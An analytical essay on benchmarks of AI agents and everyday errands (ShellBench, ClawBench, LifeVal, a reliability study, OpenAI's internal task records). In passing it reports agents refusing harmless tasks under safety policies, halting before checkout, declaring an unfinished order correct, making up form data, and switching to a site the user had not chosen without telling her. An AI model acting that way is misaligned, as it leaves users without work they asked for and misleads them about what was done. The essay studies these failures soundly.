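The finished exam has 544 prompts covering 20 skills, in text and images. They form 136 families of four, each with one original question and three variants. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the variants change the wording, the objects or the layout. Thirteen families test whether a model can follow strict rules about content and format, eight test whether it can manipulate symbols by rule, and three test basic arithmetic. The researchers left out tasks that ask for a picture so they could grade every answer objectively. They have published only about a fifth of the prompts, which makes it harder for developers to train models on the rest.

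Each prompt calls for a single reply, with no tools or agent harness, so that the score reflects the model alone. The main score, family pass^4, gives a model credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly in all four runs, for a total of 16 correct answers. Family pass@4 is more lenient and gives credit for success in at least one of four tries.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The five best each answered between 96% and 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, and all five scored 100% on family pass@4. Their family pass^4 scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, averaging 85.8%. Faisal names GPT-6.2 Astra as the model that scored 92.4%. The researchers' main chart covers twelve models, including the companies' faster and cheaper ones. All twelve scored at least 98.5% on family pass@4, but the lowest family pass^4 score was 18.6%.

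If the 16 answers were independent, a family pass^4 score of 92.4% would require a success rate of about 99.5% per answer (0.995^16 ≈ 0.92). None of the top models is that accurate on a single attempt. The best rate is 98%, which would give a family pass^4 of only 72% if errors were independent. The models score higher because their errors are concentrated in relatively few families, just as GPT-5's failures were concentrated in particular tasks in METR's tests.

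By a rough calculation, GPT-6.2 Astra's errors are concentrated in a few families of prompts. Four runs of 544 prompts produce 2,176 answers. If the model gets 98% of them right, it makes about 44 mistakes. A family pass^4 of 92.4% means all of these mistakes fall in about ten families, which contain about 165 answers. The model would then get every answer right in about 126 families and about one in four wrong in the other ten. A supervisor would gain much more from knowing which ten they are than from checking one answer in fifty at random.

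Perfect scores on family pass@4 suggest that the best models have the skill for every family but apply it inconsistently. Some of those successes may be lucky guesses, though. A model that can't count the mugs but guesses among three plausible numbers will be right at least once in four tries about 80% of the time. Pass@4 therefore tends to overestimate what a model can do, especially on questions with few possible answers.

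Kelly and colleagues found that mistakes in visual perception account for 73% of wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these mistakes than with text and symbolic problems. A plausible explanation is that a model that misreads a picture bases its later reasoning on that mistake. Longer reasoning is also one of the main ways models have improved at mathematics, so if the result holds more widely, progress in mathematics may do little for someone who needs an assistant to read a photographed receipt.

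These scores don't show that people would do better on the same test. Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that "a majority of humans can complete", a much lower standard than 16 correct answers out of 16. Someone who answered 99% of such questions correctly, with slips at random, would complete a family without a mistake 85% of the time, about the same as the average for the five best models. A fair comparison would give people the same families, repeated in the same way, and fail them on a family after one mistake. People might still do better, particularly on the pictures, but a model with a 7.6% failure rate on this scale could be as careful as a person.

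### How much the exam can show about six months of progress

Google announced, without giving figures, that frontier models had made "significant progress" on the exam over the previous six months. The claim is plausible because models have improved quickly on other tests. But the way the researchers chose the questions would produce some apparent progress even if models had not improved.

The five models that helped select the questions are all from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and a question could get in only if one of them had failed it. In an extreme case, two equally good models might each fail ten questions out of a hundred, with no overlap. An exam made up of the first model's ten failures would give that model 0% and the other 100%. Anyone who didn't know how the exam was made would conclude that the second model was far better. Newer models have an advantage of this kind over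 the five used for selection.

The distortion is smaller than in this example for three reasons. One error by any of the five models was enough to qualify a question, so each model also faces questions that only the others failed. The condition applied only to the original question in each family, not to its three variants. And a question could qualify even if the models usually answered it correctly. If each of the five models had a 90% chance of answering correctly, there would be an 88% chance of at least one error in the 20 attempts. The exam is a poor measure of how often models fail at simple questions in general, because the researchers removed those that all five models answered correctly every time.

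Google could measure the progress by running the spring and autumn models on new families that reviewers judged to be simple before seeing how any model answered. The contest for new questions won't provide such a set, because its entries are meant to be questions that current models get wrong.

### Reliability and accuracy in agents

Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton University, treat repeatability as only one part of reliability. Drawing on how engineers certify aircraft, nuclear plants and cars, they divide the reliability of an agent into four dimensions and measure them with twelve metrics:

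- consistency, or whether an agent that repeats a task gets the same outcome, takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of time and money;
- robustness, or whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user phrases the request differently;
- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right and separates its successes from its failures;
- safety, or how often it breaks a rule and how much harm that does.

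The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two existing benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an assistant to browse the web and work with files. In τ-bench, agents deal with airline customers who want to change bookings or get refunds. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because another team had found errors in the remaining 24.

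Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made the agent's tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as field names and date formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. Another language model then judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, while overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Most models handled broken tools and changed formats well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the request. Outcome consistency remained low in all models, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run.

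The newest models did break fewer rules, and most violations did little harm, though wrong charges and refunds were still the most common kind. Recent models' confidence also came closer to their real success rates. But an agent that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its user still can't tell which results to check. To show that, its confidence has to be lower when it is wrong. Newer models were generally better at distinguishing their right results from their wrong ones on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models were worse.

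The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how Rabanser and colleagues define reliability. They score outcome consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If an agent that always failed a task starts passing it in half its runs, it becomes more useful to anyone who checks its work, but its consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0. The researchers intend this, because they want a measure that is independent of capability. As a result, a model can look less reliable simply because it has started to succeed at harder tasks.

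Outcome consistency also makes up only one ninth of the overall score. The researchers average it with two other kinds of consistency, then average the result with robustness and predictability, and report safety separately. One of the other kinds is whether the agent takes the same path every time. A user who wants the right refund may not care whether the agent looked up the booking or the customer first, although an auditor might. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of consistency can be undesirable in open-ended creative work, and suggest leaving it out of the score for such tasks.

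Another objection, which they discuss themselves, is that sufficient capability would make a separate measure of reliability redundant. Arithmetic supports this when accuracy is high. An agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs must have an average outcome consistency of at least 0.64, and at 100% accuracy the figure must be 1. But at 50% accuracy, consistency can range from 0, if the agent has an even chance of passing each task, to 1, if it always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest. The measure is most informative for agents that are good enough to use but still fail often, as many current ones do.

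The experiment also had only 26 customer-service tasks, one harness per benchmark, and five runs, which give only a rough estimate of a success rate. Other researchers found a mistake in the preprint's calculation of outcome consistency before the paper appeared in the proceedings of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The newest models in the proceedings version include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the results don't cover GPT-6 Astra or its successors.

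METR's growing 80% horizons and Princeton's nearly flat reliability scores can both be right. For example, last year's agent might have always passed 40% of a user's tasks, always failed 40% and passed the other 20% half the time. If this year's agent always passes 70%, always fails 10% and still passes the other 20% half the time, its average outcome consistency is 0.8 in both years, but the share of tasks the user can rely on it to complete has risen from 40% to 70%. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) aims to measure breadth and reliability together, which would capture that gain. The user would still have to find out which 20% of tasks the agent completes only some of the time.

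## Everyday errands: what agents fail at and whether they improve

Ordinary errands show the same split between tasks an agent always completes and tasks it never does. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 errands, such as choosing a restaurant or moving a clinic appointment, with three attempts at each in every setup. The agents worked in simulated workspaces that held the relevant files, so most failures came from how they used what they had. On a real website or on the phone, an agent can also fail because it can't log in or because a business won't deal with a machine.

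### One request and 180 files

Koc and colleagues started from about 10.5 million requests that users of personal AI assistants had agreed to share for research. Software grouped similar requests. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, examined the 250 largest groups, discarded 17 as incoherent and wrote a short scenario for each of the rest. Developers turned scenarios into tasks by adding e-mails, calendars, receipts, spreadsheets and simulated applications, sometimes including phishing messages or outdated records. Two annotators checked each workspace, and two senior reviewers had to accept the finished task. The median request is 43 words long and comes with 188 files.

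In one task, the assistant has to find a place for Zainab and three friends to have dinner that evening. It must write her a short note that recommends one restaurant, rules out the close alternatives and names the files it relied on for budget and timing. A saved web page lists Marlowe Bistro as open, but a private party has taken it over, according to an e-mail from that afternoon. Baan Thai has a free table, but at its Battersea branch, not the one in Bloomsbury. One guest can't eat shellfish, another can't eat sesame, and Zainab has to be back online by 8.45. Kesar Kitchen meets every condition and has already confirmed a table.

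Of 531 attempts by the 12 models, 522 chose Kesar Kitchen, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because the note didn't name all the required files. They received the same failing grade as a note sending four people to a closed restaurant. Zainab would still have had her dinner, but she had asked for the file names, and without them she would have to search the folder herself to check the recommendation.

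The strictness comes from the scoring. Ninety of the tasks each have a list of criteria, typically seven or eight, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. Some criteria cover correctness and others cover safety, such as keeping a private note out of a reply. The other ten tasks have their own code tests. If a task had eight criteria and an agent met each one 95% of the time, independently, it would pass only 66% of the time.

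Koc and colleagues also rescored the attempts more leniently. Dropping the criteria on naming sources raised the pass rate of the best model, GPT-6 Astra, from 62.5% to 70.5%. Also dropping the criteria on spotting out-of-date information raised it to 74.7%. Strict grading therefore explains some of the failures, but the best model still failed about a quarter of its attempts under the most lenient rules.

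### Three attempts at each errand

GPT-6 Astra's results over repeated attempts are far from what independent attempts would produce. If each attempt had a 62.5% chance of success regardless of the others, the model would succeed at least once in three tries 94.7% of the time (1 − 0.375³) and in all three 24.4% of the time (0.625³).

| Result of three attempts | GPT-6 Astra | If attempts were independent |
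|---|---|---|
| At least one success | 75.1% | 94.7% |
| Three successes | 48.8% | 24.4% |
| No success | 24.9% | 5.3% |
| Mixed results | 26.3% | 70.3% |

Astra succeeded every time in about half of 1,500 sets of three attempts, and never in about a quarter. The sets cover 100 errands in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort. Astra may always complete an errand in one harness but fail it in another. It succeeded in all three attempts in 54.7% of sets in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and in 37.7% of sets in Anthropic's Claude Code.

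About two thirds of Astra's failed attempts came on tasks it failed all three times, so trying again would usually not have helped. Even a user who could always recognise a correct result would get one only 75% of the time with three attempts, 13 percentage points more often than with a single attempt.

Some of the mixed results may come from the grading. GPT-6.1 Sol judged the 90 tasks that have criteria, but it was also one of the models tested and came third with 61.4%. To check the grading, human annotators graded a sample of individual criteria without seeing the model's verdicts. The model and the annotators agreed on 89.9% of the 278 decisions for which the annotators had a usable answer. The annotators agreed with 186 of the model's 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails, and on safety criteria they agreed with 10 of 17 fails.

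An otherwise perfect attempt fails if the judge wrongly fails one criterion, so some failed attempts may have deserved to pass. The judge also wrongly passed 12 of the 76 criteria that the annotators failed. The net effect is unknown because people graded only individual criteria, not whole attempts. In a separate check, the judge graded the same 40 submissions repeatedly and gave six of them at least one pass and one fail. A set with two passes and one fail may therefore contain three equally good answers.

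### What the agents overlook

The failure that drew the most press attention was on a task that required a plan for a school pick-up between 3:45 and 4:10 p.m. The plan had to have a backup arranged in time, and a work call had to be given up if nobody else could collect the child. Agents failed to meet this requirement in 79.5% of attempts, which UA.News describes as the rate at which agents ignored the pick-up.

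That figure pools all 12 models, including small and cheap ones, so it isn't the failure rate of the best assistants. It also counts both answers that send the parent to the call instead of the pick-up and answers that don't mention the pick-up. Koc and colleagues judge that an answer can fail six of the ten most-failed safety criteria, among the tasks they are making public, just by leaving something out. They conclude that these criteria partly measure whether an answer is complete, though for a parent who relied on the plan, an omission might be as bad as a wrong instruction.

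Other failures were recommendations that could do damage if someone followed them. In 40.3% of attempts to reconcile a set of freight charges, agents recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. In about one in six attempts to answer a clinic, they offered an appointment that clashed with a fixed work or family commitment. A third of attempts to plan a trip to Oxford either failed to reject a train page saved from an earlier journey or kept a non-refundable seat that prevented a pick-up.

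None of these errands needs specialist knowledge, and each record is easy to read. But the agent has to notice, without being told, that one record cancels or limits another. An experienced human assistant does this almost without thinking, which is probably why such mistakes look foolish.

Astra was the safest model, but it failed at least one safety criterion in 9.4% of its attempts, compared with 15.7% across all models. Even when it met every correctness criterion, it failed at least one safety criterion 6.5% of the time. A user who checked only whether the answer was right would miss these failures, which include revealing private information.

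### How much a different harness helps

A poor harness can make a good model look bad, and running the same model in several harnesses gives a rough idea of how often this happens. Across the 11 models that ran in all five harnesses, model choice accounted for 95.7% of the variation in pass rates and harness choice for 0.4%. These figures exaggerate the gap between the two because the weakest models score so far below the best. Among the top five models, model choice accounted for 65.6% of the variation and harness choice for 16.5%.

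Astra's average pass rate ranged from 55.4% in the Claude Code harness to 65.3% in Pi, which is also cheaper to run. That gap is much larger than the 1.1 points separating the three leading models. No combination of model, harness and effort level passed more than 67.3% of attempts, so a poor choice among these five harnesses can't explain the remaining third, although all five might share a weakness.

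Some failures come from the way a model and a harness work together. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in Pi but only 38.1% in Claude Code, where it left no files in 18.9% of attempts. Among the Claude Code attempts that did leave files, it passed 47%. Attempts that delivered nothing therefore account for about half of the gap, and they are little evidence of the model's judgement of the errand.

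According to UA.News, the researchers did not test the harnesses inside Meta's Muse, Anthropic's Claude Duet or Dots, so people who use these consumer products could get better or worse results than the same models did in ShellBench.

### OpenAI's own test

ShellBench has tested only one generation of leading models, so it can't show whether they are improving. OpenAI has compared two generations on LifeVal, a private test of everyday tasks that it announced on 2 November 2026. The company began with American and international surveys of how people spend their time. It then asked 3,995 people what they most wanted from a personal assistant, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准*.

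About 100 users wrote the tasks, the personal details they would give the model and the criteria for a good result. HeadTopics reports that they had to show they knew what a right answer looked like. Someone who proposed a financial-planning task, for instance, was supposed to have worked with a financial adviser for several years. This is a sensible way to write criteria for tasks whose results are partly a matter of taste, and it starts from what people want done rather than from known model mistakes.

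TRT Haber's *OpenAI yapay zekanın gündelik insan görevlerindeki başarı sonuçlarını açıkladı* also gives the overall rise from GPT-5.2's 49.3% to GPT-6 Astra's 80%, and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI ने लॉन्च किया LifeVal* (2026) lists results for five individual tasks:

- finding a home that suits a family's budget and needs, 100%;
- organising volunteers before a flood, 98%;
- arranging to watch a match with a grandmother who lives far away, 96.3%;
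- choosing a kindergarten near a new home, 93.1%;
- planning meals for a parent with diabetes, 90.4%.

These five average about 96%. Since the overall score is 80%, the model must do considerably worse on some of the tasks OpenAI didn't choose as examples. Those tasks would be the most useful for judging whether a limit exists.

IT之家 points out that OpenAI has not released the full set of tasks, the scoring code, error ranges or a reproducible leaderboard, so outsiders can't check the results. Without the scoring code, it is unclear what 93.1% on the kindergarten task means. It could mean that about one attempt in fourteen failed, or that a typical answer met 93% of the criteria, in which case nearly every answer might have failed under ShellBench's rule. For the same reason, comparing Astra's 80% here with its 62.5% in ShellBench is meaningless.

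OpenAI has also spent a year using LifeVal to "measure and improve" its models, in the words of a company post quoted by ETV Bharat. This is fair if the test consists of things customers want, but it may have raised scores faster than performance on errands outside the test.

A developer's private test can still provide evidence against a ceiling. If the tasks and scoring stay the same and a newer model clearly passes the level where an older one stopped, that level was not the limit for those tasks. The test provides much weaker evidence for a ceiling. If Astra's successors all scored about 80%, the cause might be the models, vague criteria, a weak harness or websites that block agents, and only OpenAI would have the records to find out. Companies also have little reason to publicise tests on which their models have stopped improving, so published tests will tend to show progress.

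### Other signs of improvement

Other comparisons also show gains. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and GPT-6 Astra 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a desktop computer, and that the time per task fell from about 75 minutes to about 40. Independent researchers compared two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on ShellBench. V4 Pro passed 21.1% of attempts, while the newer V4.1 Flash passed 39.7% at roughly a third of the cost per attempt. Neither model ranks near the top of the table.

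In an older test, described in *ChatGPT Agent*, Lee (2025) gave two OpenAI agents the same picture of a shopping list a month apart. In June 2025, Operator read five bananas as fifteen and left out the Cheerios. Even after Lee corrected the list, it put only 13 of the 16 items in the cart. In July, its successor, ChatGPT Agent, found 15 of the 16 but missed the onions. Lee thought the new agent was dramatically better but still not reliable enough to trust. Users still had to check the cart before paying.

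Agents appear to be getting better at errands, though nobody outside the companies has yet measured how quickly the leading ones are improving. ShellBench could be used to measure this once the next generation of agents arrives. Koc and colleagues have marked only 20 of its 100 tasks for release, which should make it harder for developers to train on the other 80.

### Errands on live websites

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 tasks across 144 real websites, including shopping, booking appointments and applying for jobs. For each task, a person completed the errand and identified the final request that would place the order or send the form. When an agent sent the same request, software recorded it and blocked it before it reached the site. Agents therefore faced the real pages, logins and security checks without buying anything.

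The people who completed the tasks took a median of 4 minutes 26 seconds. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model in the April 2026 study, succeeded on 33.3% of the tasks, and the runner-up, Qwen 3.5, on 26.1%. There were 68 tasks that all eight models failed. Sonnet 4.6 was also the judge, but its score doesn't depend on lenient judging, since a human reviewer passed 34.6% of its attempts.

GPT-5.4 scored only 6.5%, although METR estimates its 50% time horizon on software tasks at 5.7 hours. Much of the gap comes from the model giving up. GPT-5.4 used its browser tools a median of four times per task, compared with 61 for Sonnet 4.6. When asked to set up a meeting poll, it tried to control the calendar with scripts, failed, and offered to use a different website. Three other models in the study completed the task, including Qwen 3.5, which clicked through the calendar.

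All eight models date from April 2026 or earlier, so the scores do not measure today's agents. Repeating the test would not isolate the models' progress, because websites also change their layouts and their defences against automated visitors. A more capable agent could score lower if more sites blocked it.

### Judgement, access and refusal

An agent can fail at an errand for several reasons, which have different remedies. It may use poor judgement, doing the wrong thing even though it has the information and permission it needs, such as recommending that someone pay the same bill twice. It may lack access because nobody has given it a login, a tool or a necessary fact. Or a business or website may refuse to deal with automated callers, however competent they are.

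An agent may fail an errand because of its own judgement or because of its circumstances. One way to tell which is to ask whether a careful person would have succeeded with the same tools, information and treatment by the business. If so, the agent's judgement was at fault. If not, we learn little about the model from the failure.

Zhang and colleagues inspected 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failures and labelled what went wrong, sometimes with more than one label. The right-hand column below adds the most likely cause.

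| What went wrong | Labels | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|
| A defence against bots blocked the agent | 8 | Refusal |
| The agent stopped before the final submission | 7 | Unclear |
| The agent got stuck at login or sign-up | 5 | Mostly access |
| The agent chose the wrong version of a product | 4 | Judgement |
| The agent repeated itself on a changing page | 3 | Judgement or harness |
| The agent made up information for a form | 2 | Judgement |

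Only six of the 29 labels clearly indicate poor judgement, and one of those is doubtful. In that case, a customer had asked DoorDash for a Big Mac and a 20-piece box of McNuggets. The judge faulted the agent for adding a 20-piece box instead of two boxes of ten, apparently because the person who first did the task had ordered two boxes. The agent did fail, but mainly because it declared the order correct and never completed a valid checkout.

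The seven early stops are the hardest to classify. On one cosmetics site, Sonnet 4.6 found a suitable cleanser and serum, added both to the basket and stopped halfway through typing the address at checkout. Zhang and colleagues interpret such cases as hesitation before a step with consequences, and they found that agents sometimes refuse harmless tasks because of their safety policies. A model trained to be cautious about spending money may be able to place the order. The errand still needs oversight because the customer has to finish it, but this isn't evidence of a limit on the model's skill.

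An assistant's own maker can cause access failures. When Lee's ChatGPT Agent tried to log in to the grocery chain Harris Teeter, the site redirected it to a page belonging to the parent company, Kroger. OpenAI's safeguard apparently treated the unfamiliar address as irrelevant to the conversation and blocked it. The shop was willing to serve the agent, and the model had correctly identified the need to log in. OpenAI could have removed this obstacle without changing the model.

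An agent can also show poor judgement when a site blocks it. Zhang and colleagues asked GLM-5, a Chinese model, to apply for a flat on the property site Zillow, which required it to press and hold a button to show it was human. The agent recognised the test, failed to get past it, and moved to another property site, where it never selected a flat. It could not have completed the original task alone, but a good assistant would have told the customer, who could have passed the check in seconds, instead of abandoning the site she had chosen.

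The 26 failures are a small sample from one model, so the proportions in the table may not hold elsewhere. The researchers also excluded tasks that required a code sent by telephone or a government identity document. Many everyday tasks require these, which suggests that access and refusal cause a larger share of failures outside the test.

### The people behind the assistants

Companies that sell AI assistants use people to cover all of these gaps. The Dazzle worker who sorted out the mix-up over the glass corrected the assistant's judgement, and Wajo's staff deal with refusals by solving CAPTCHAs. Duckbill may be right that people still have better judgement about the real world, but it sells human help and so has an obvious interest in that view.

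Telephone calls are harder to interpret. Meta's Muse agent also uses human callers. Koc and colleagues cite Meta's report that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse within six weeks of its launch. A company might employ callers because its model loses track of conversations, because it hasn't connected the model to a telephone line, or because receptionists hang up on automated voices. A customer who gets her restaurant reservation can't tell which reason applies.

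The use of people to back up software on everyday errands is older than today's agents. In 2018 Google introduced Duplex, a system that telephoned restaurants to make bookings in a lifelike voice. Google told the New York Times in 2019 that people started about a quarter of the calls and stepped in during about 15% of those the software started, so people were involved in roughly 36% of all calls. In most of those, a person made the call from the start and the software wasn't tried, so 36% is not the software's failure rate.

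To separate the causes, human callers could open with the same announcement as the software, that an automated assistant is calling. If businesses hung up on them just as often, a better model wouldn't help. If the human callers completed far more bookings, the software's handling of the conversation would be at fault.

Businesses could refuse agents more often as more people use them for errands, because each business has to decide whether it wants the extra automated traffic. Success rates on live websites and phone calls might then stay flat for years even as the models improved. On a chart, this would look like a capability ceiling, although the limit would be what businesses allow.

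## From clean tests to real work

Most tests leave out the colleagues, unwritten habits and managers who change their minds that an agent would face in paid work. A clean task is self-contained, fully specified and can be checked automatically, while a messy one lacks some of these properties. METR describes its own tasks as much cleaner than economically valuable work, and it has found that agents do worse on the messier ones. The open questions are how much worse they do and whether the gap is closing.

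### What a clean test removes

Suppose a manager writes to an assistant, "Can you update the sales slides for Thursday?" A test-maker would turn this into a clean task by attaching the right slides and spreadsheet, specifying the quarter, and having a program compare the twelve numbers in the finished table with the correct ones. In the office, there are three versions of the slides, and the assistant has to know that this client wants figures before tax. A colleague is editing the same file. On Wednesday the manager drops a product from the presentation, which changes the totals and the order of the slides. A program also can't check whether the client will follow the argument, even if every number is right.

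Test-makers have good reasons to tidy up a request like this. METR makes its tasks self-contained to be fair to both the models and the people it times, and automatic scoring lets it process about a thousand attempts per model. Most AI benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained and easily verified tasks, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

But tidying removes some of the difficulty. *Against the METR graph*, by Nathan Witkin, quotes Kwa and colleagues' list of differences between their tasks and real ones. Software can score every task, which leaves little room for open-ended answers or value judgements. No task involves working with or against other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. The sales slides differ from METR's tasks in nearly all these ways.

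An agent that can't update the table when it has the right files is unlikely to manage the office version, so success on clean tasks is a rough upper limit on success at messy ones. The limit is only rough because an assistant in an office can get help that isn't available in the tests, such as asking which version to use or copying the layout from last month's slides. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that we learn "almost nothing" from METR's benchmark about whether AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

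### Passing the tests and being good enough to use

METR found that agents perform substantially worse when scored holistically, on whether their work as a whole is good enough, than when scored algorithmically, with a fixed, automatic check.

A code change, for example, may fix the reported bug and pass every test but still duplicate existing code, ignore the project's conventions and leave the documentation out of date. The program's maintainer looks for these defects, which the tests don't cover, and would either send the change back or clean it up herself.

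Failures on the untested requirements compound, as they do on ShellBench's lists of criteria. If an agent's repairs pass the tests 60% of the time, and it independently meets each of three further requirements 80% of the time, only 31% of its repairs are ready to use (0.6 × 0.8³), and its user has to deal with the other 69%.

How much she has to do is a separate matter. The agent may still save her hours if most of the rejected repairs need five minutes of tidying, but it could waste her time if they need rewriting. People's repairs can also pass the tests and fail a review, so a fair comparison would have reviewers judge human and agent repairs without knowing which were which.

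Automatic scoring can also be too harsh, as when ShellBench failed restaurant recommendations for not naming every file. METR's result suggests that on its tasks, automatic scoring errs mostly by being too lenient. Training may be part of the reason, since a model rewarded for passing tests gets no reward for writing documentation that the tests ignore. If this is the main cause, the gap between automatic scores and lower holistic ones could grow with each generation. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison on successive models to find out.

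### OpenAI's records of its staff's tasks

Companies can avoid much of this tidying by studying the tasks their own staff give to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, covers January to July. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how each task turned out, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Success rates generally rose in several groups, but more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention.

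An intervention doesn't always mean the agent failed. The researcher might have corrected a bug, supplied a file location she had forgotten to mention, or changed her mind about the experiment. Of these, only the bug is clear evidence that the agent did poor work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its second report under that main title, was published on 18 November and estimates how often agents finish tasks on their own. Besides doubling on two- to four-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% in March to 35% in October on four- to eight-hour tasks. The kind of work affects the rate at least as much as its length does. The table below combines OpenAI's figures with others from its report that appear in TechRadar and in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. Some rows are broad categories and others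 are specific tasks, so they may overlap.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

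Agents do worst at writing code, although automatic checks have helped them most in programming. They do much better at communication, which no program can reliably grade. This may be because code for running models has to fit into a large private system with partly unwritten rules, while a message to a colleague can be useful without being perfect. The classifier's standard may also be lower for messages than for code, or the coding tasks may be longer.

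OpenAI's September figures also leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 40 clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain. The published success rate would be 57%, but the true rate could be anything from 40% to 70%. Uncertain outcomes are probably most common in open-ended work, so the remaining tasks are likely to be cleaner than researchers' everyday work.

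### When people delegate different tasks

OpenAI warns that part of the rise in its agents' success rates may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports.

Changes in what people delegate to AI can also hide progress. Suppose people give an older model, A, mostly easy tasks, but trust AI with harder work by the time a newer model, B, arrives.

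| | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Share of tasks that are easy | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Model B | 97% | 70% | 37% | 80% |

Model A's overall success rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%, and Model B's is also 80% (0.37 × 97% + 0.63 × 70%). B is better at both kinds of task. It would succeed 92% of the time on A's old mix of work, while A would succeed only 59% of the time on B's. But someone who looks only at the overall rate sees no progress, and users still find that one result in five is wrong.

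Grouping tasks by length, as OpenAI does, solves part of the problem, because a shift from ten-minute jobs to three-hour ones no longer lowers the overall score. But tasks of the same length can still differ greatly in difficulty. At OpenAI's success rates, a group split evenly between monitoring training runs and writing code to run models would average 52%. If monitoring rose to 70% of the group, the same model would average 63%.

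It is unclear which way OpenAI's figures are biased. In its September report, the company says that staff increasingly delegated higher-level and longer work, which would tend to lower success rates. It also says that technical help and monitoring grew notably between January and August, which would raise the rates because these are the two specific tasks at which agents do best.

A change in the mix of tasks probably can't account for the whole increase since March. At the October success rates for monitoring and for code that runs models, monitoring's share of tasks would have to rise from zero to 39% to lift the average from 25% to 46%. This estimate is rough because those rates cover tasks of all lengths, but researchers would have to change their mix of tasks drastically to nearly double the success rate without a better model.

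OpenAI could give a firmer answer by publishing rates for each kind of work within each length group, then applying the March mix to every month. It could also save a sample of March tasks and give them to October's agents. But a saved task can't include the researcher who answered questions or changed the plan during the original work, so making tasks exactly repeatable would remove some of the messiness the company set out to study.

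### Sixteen minutes or nine hours

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that agents do far worse on real work than benchmarks imply. He calculates that they reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because Naam adjusts for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. The Google figure covers a single period and comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published with Gemini 4 Argon.

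He compares these figures with estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score for each model. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% time horizon doubled with each gain of about five points on the index. Applied to newer models, this trend gives horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its figure, and about six hours for Google, 41 times its figure. As evidence that the gap is widening, he cites the OpenAI figure, which grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict.

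OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America. So the gap exists, but its size depends on several choices in Naam's calculation.

Part of the 33-fold gap comes from extrapolation. In early October, the longest 80% horizon in METR's data was about three hours, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is 12 times Naam's OpenAI figure. The 33-fold figure depends on the five-point rule still holding for models stronger than the ones it came from. It may well hold, but a small change in the slope would make a large difference after several doublings.

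The comparison also depends on whose working time the companies estimated. METR times newcomers, while OpenAI refers only to the time a human would take. Naam allows for a gap of up to tenfold for this reason. By METR's ratios, newcomers take roughly 5 to 18 times as long as insiders. If OpenAI's estimates are for insiders, the 16 minutes would become 80 minutes to almost five hours for newcomers, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to between two- and sevenfold. The gap would stay at 33-fold if the estimates are for newcomers.

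Naam's choice of an 80% success threshold makes the result very sensitive to requests that fail for reasons other than length, such as a missing file or an ambiguous instruction. The next table shows the effect on a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of four hours under METR's formula (with a steepness of 1) when a fixed share of requests fail regardless of length.

| Requests that fail at any length | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
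|---|---|---|
| None | 4 hours | 60 minutes |
| 10% | 3 hours 12 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 15% | 2 hours 48 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 20% | 2 hours 24 minutes | None |

When 15% of requests fail in this way, the 80% horizon falls by three quarters and the 50% horizon by less than a third. At 20%, no model can exceed 80% success at any task length. A chart of progress would then show a plateau even if models became perfect at every request they could fulfil. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove the impossible requests, so his result depends on how many he identified correctly.

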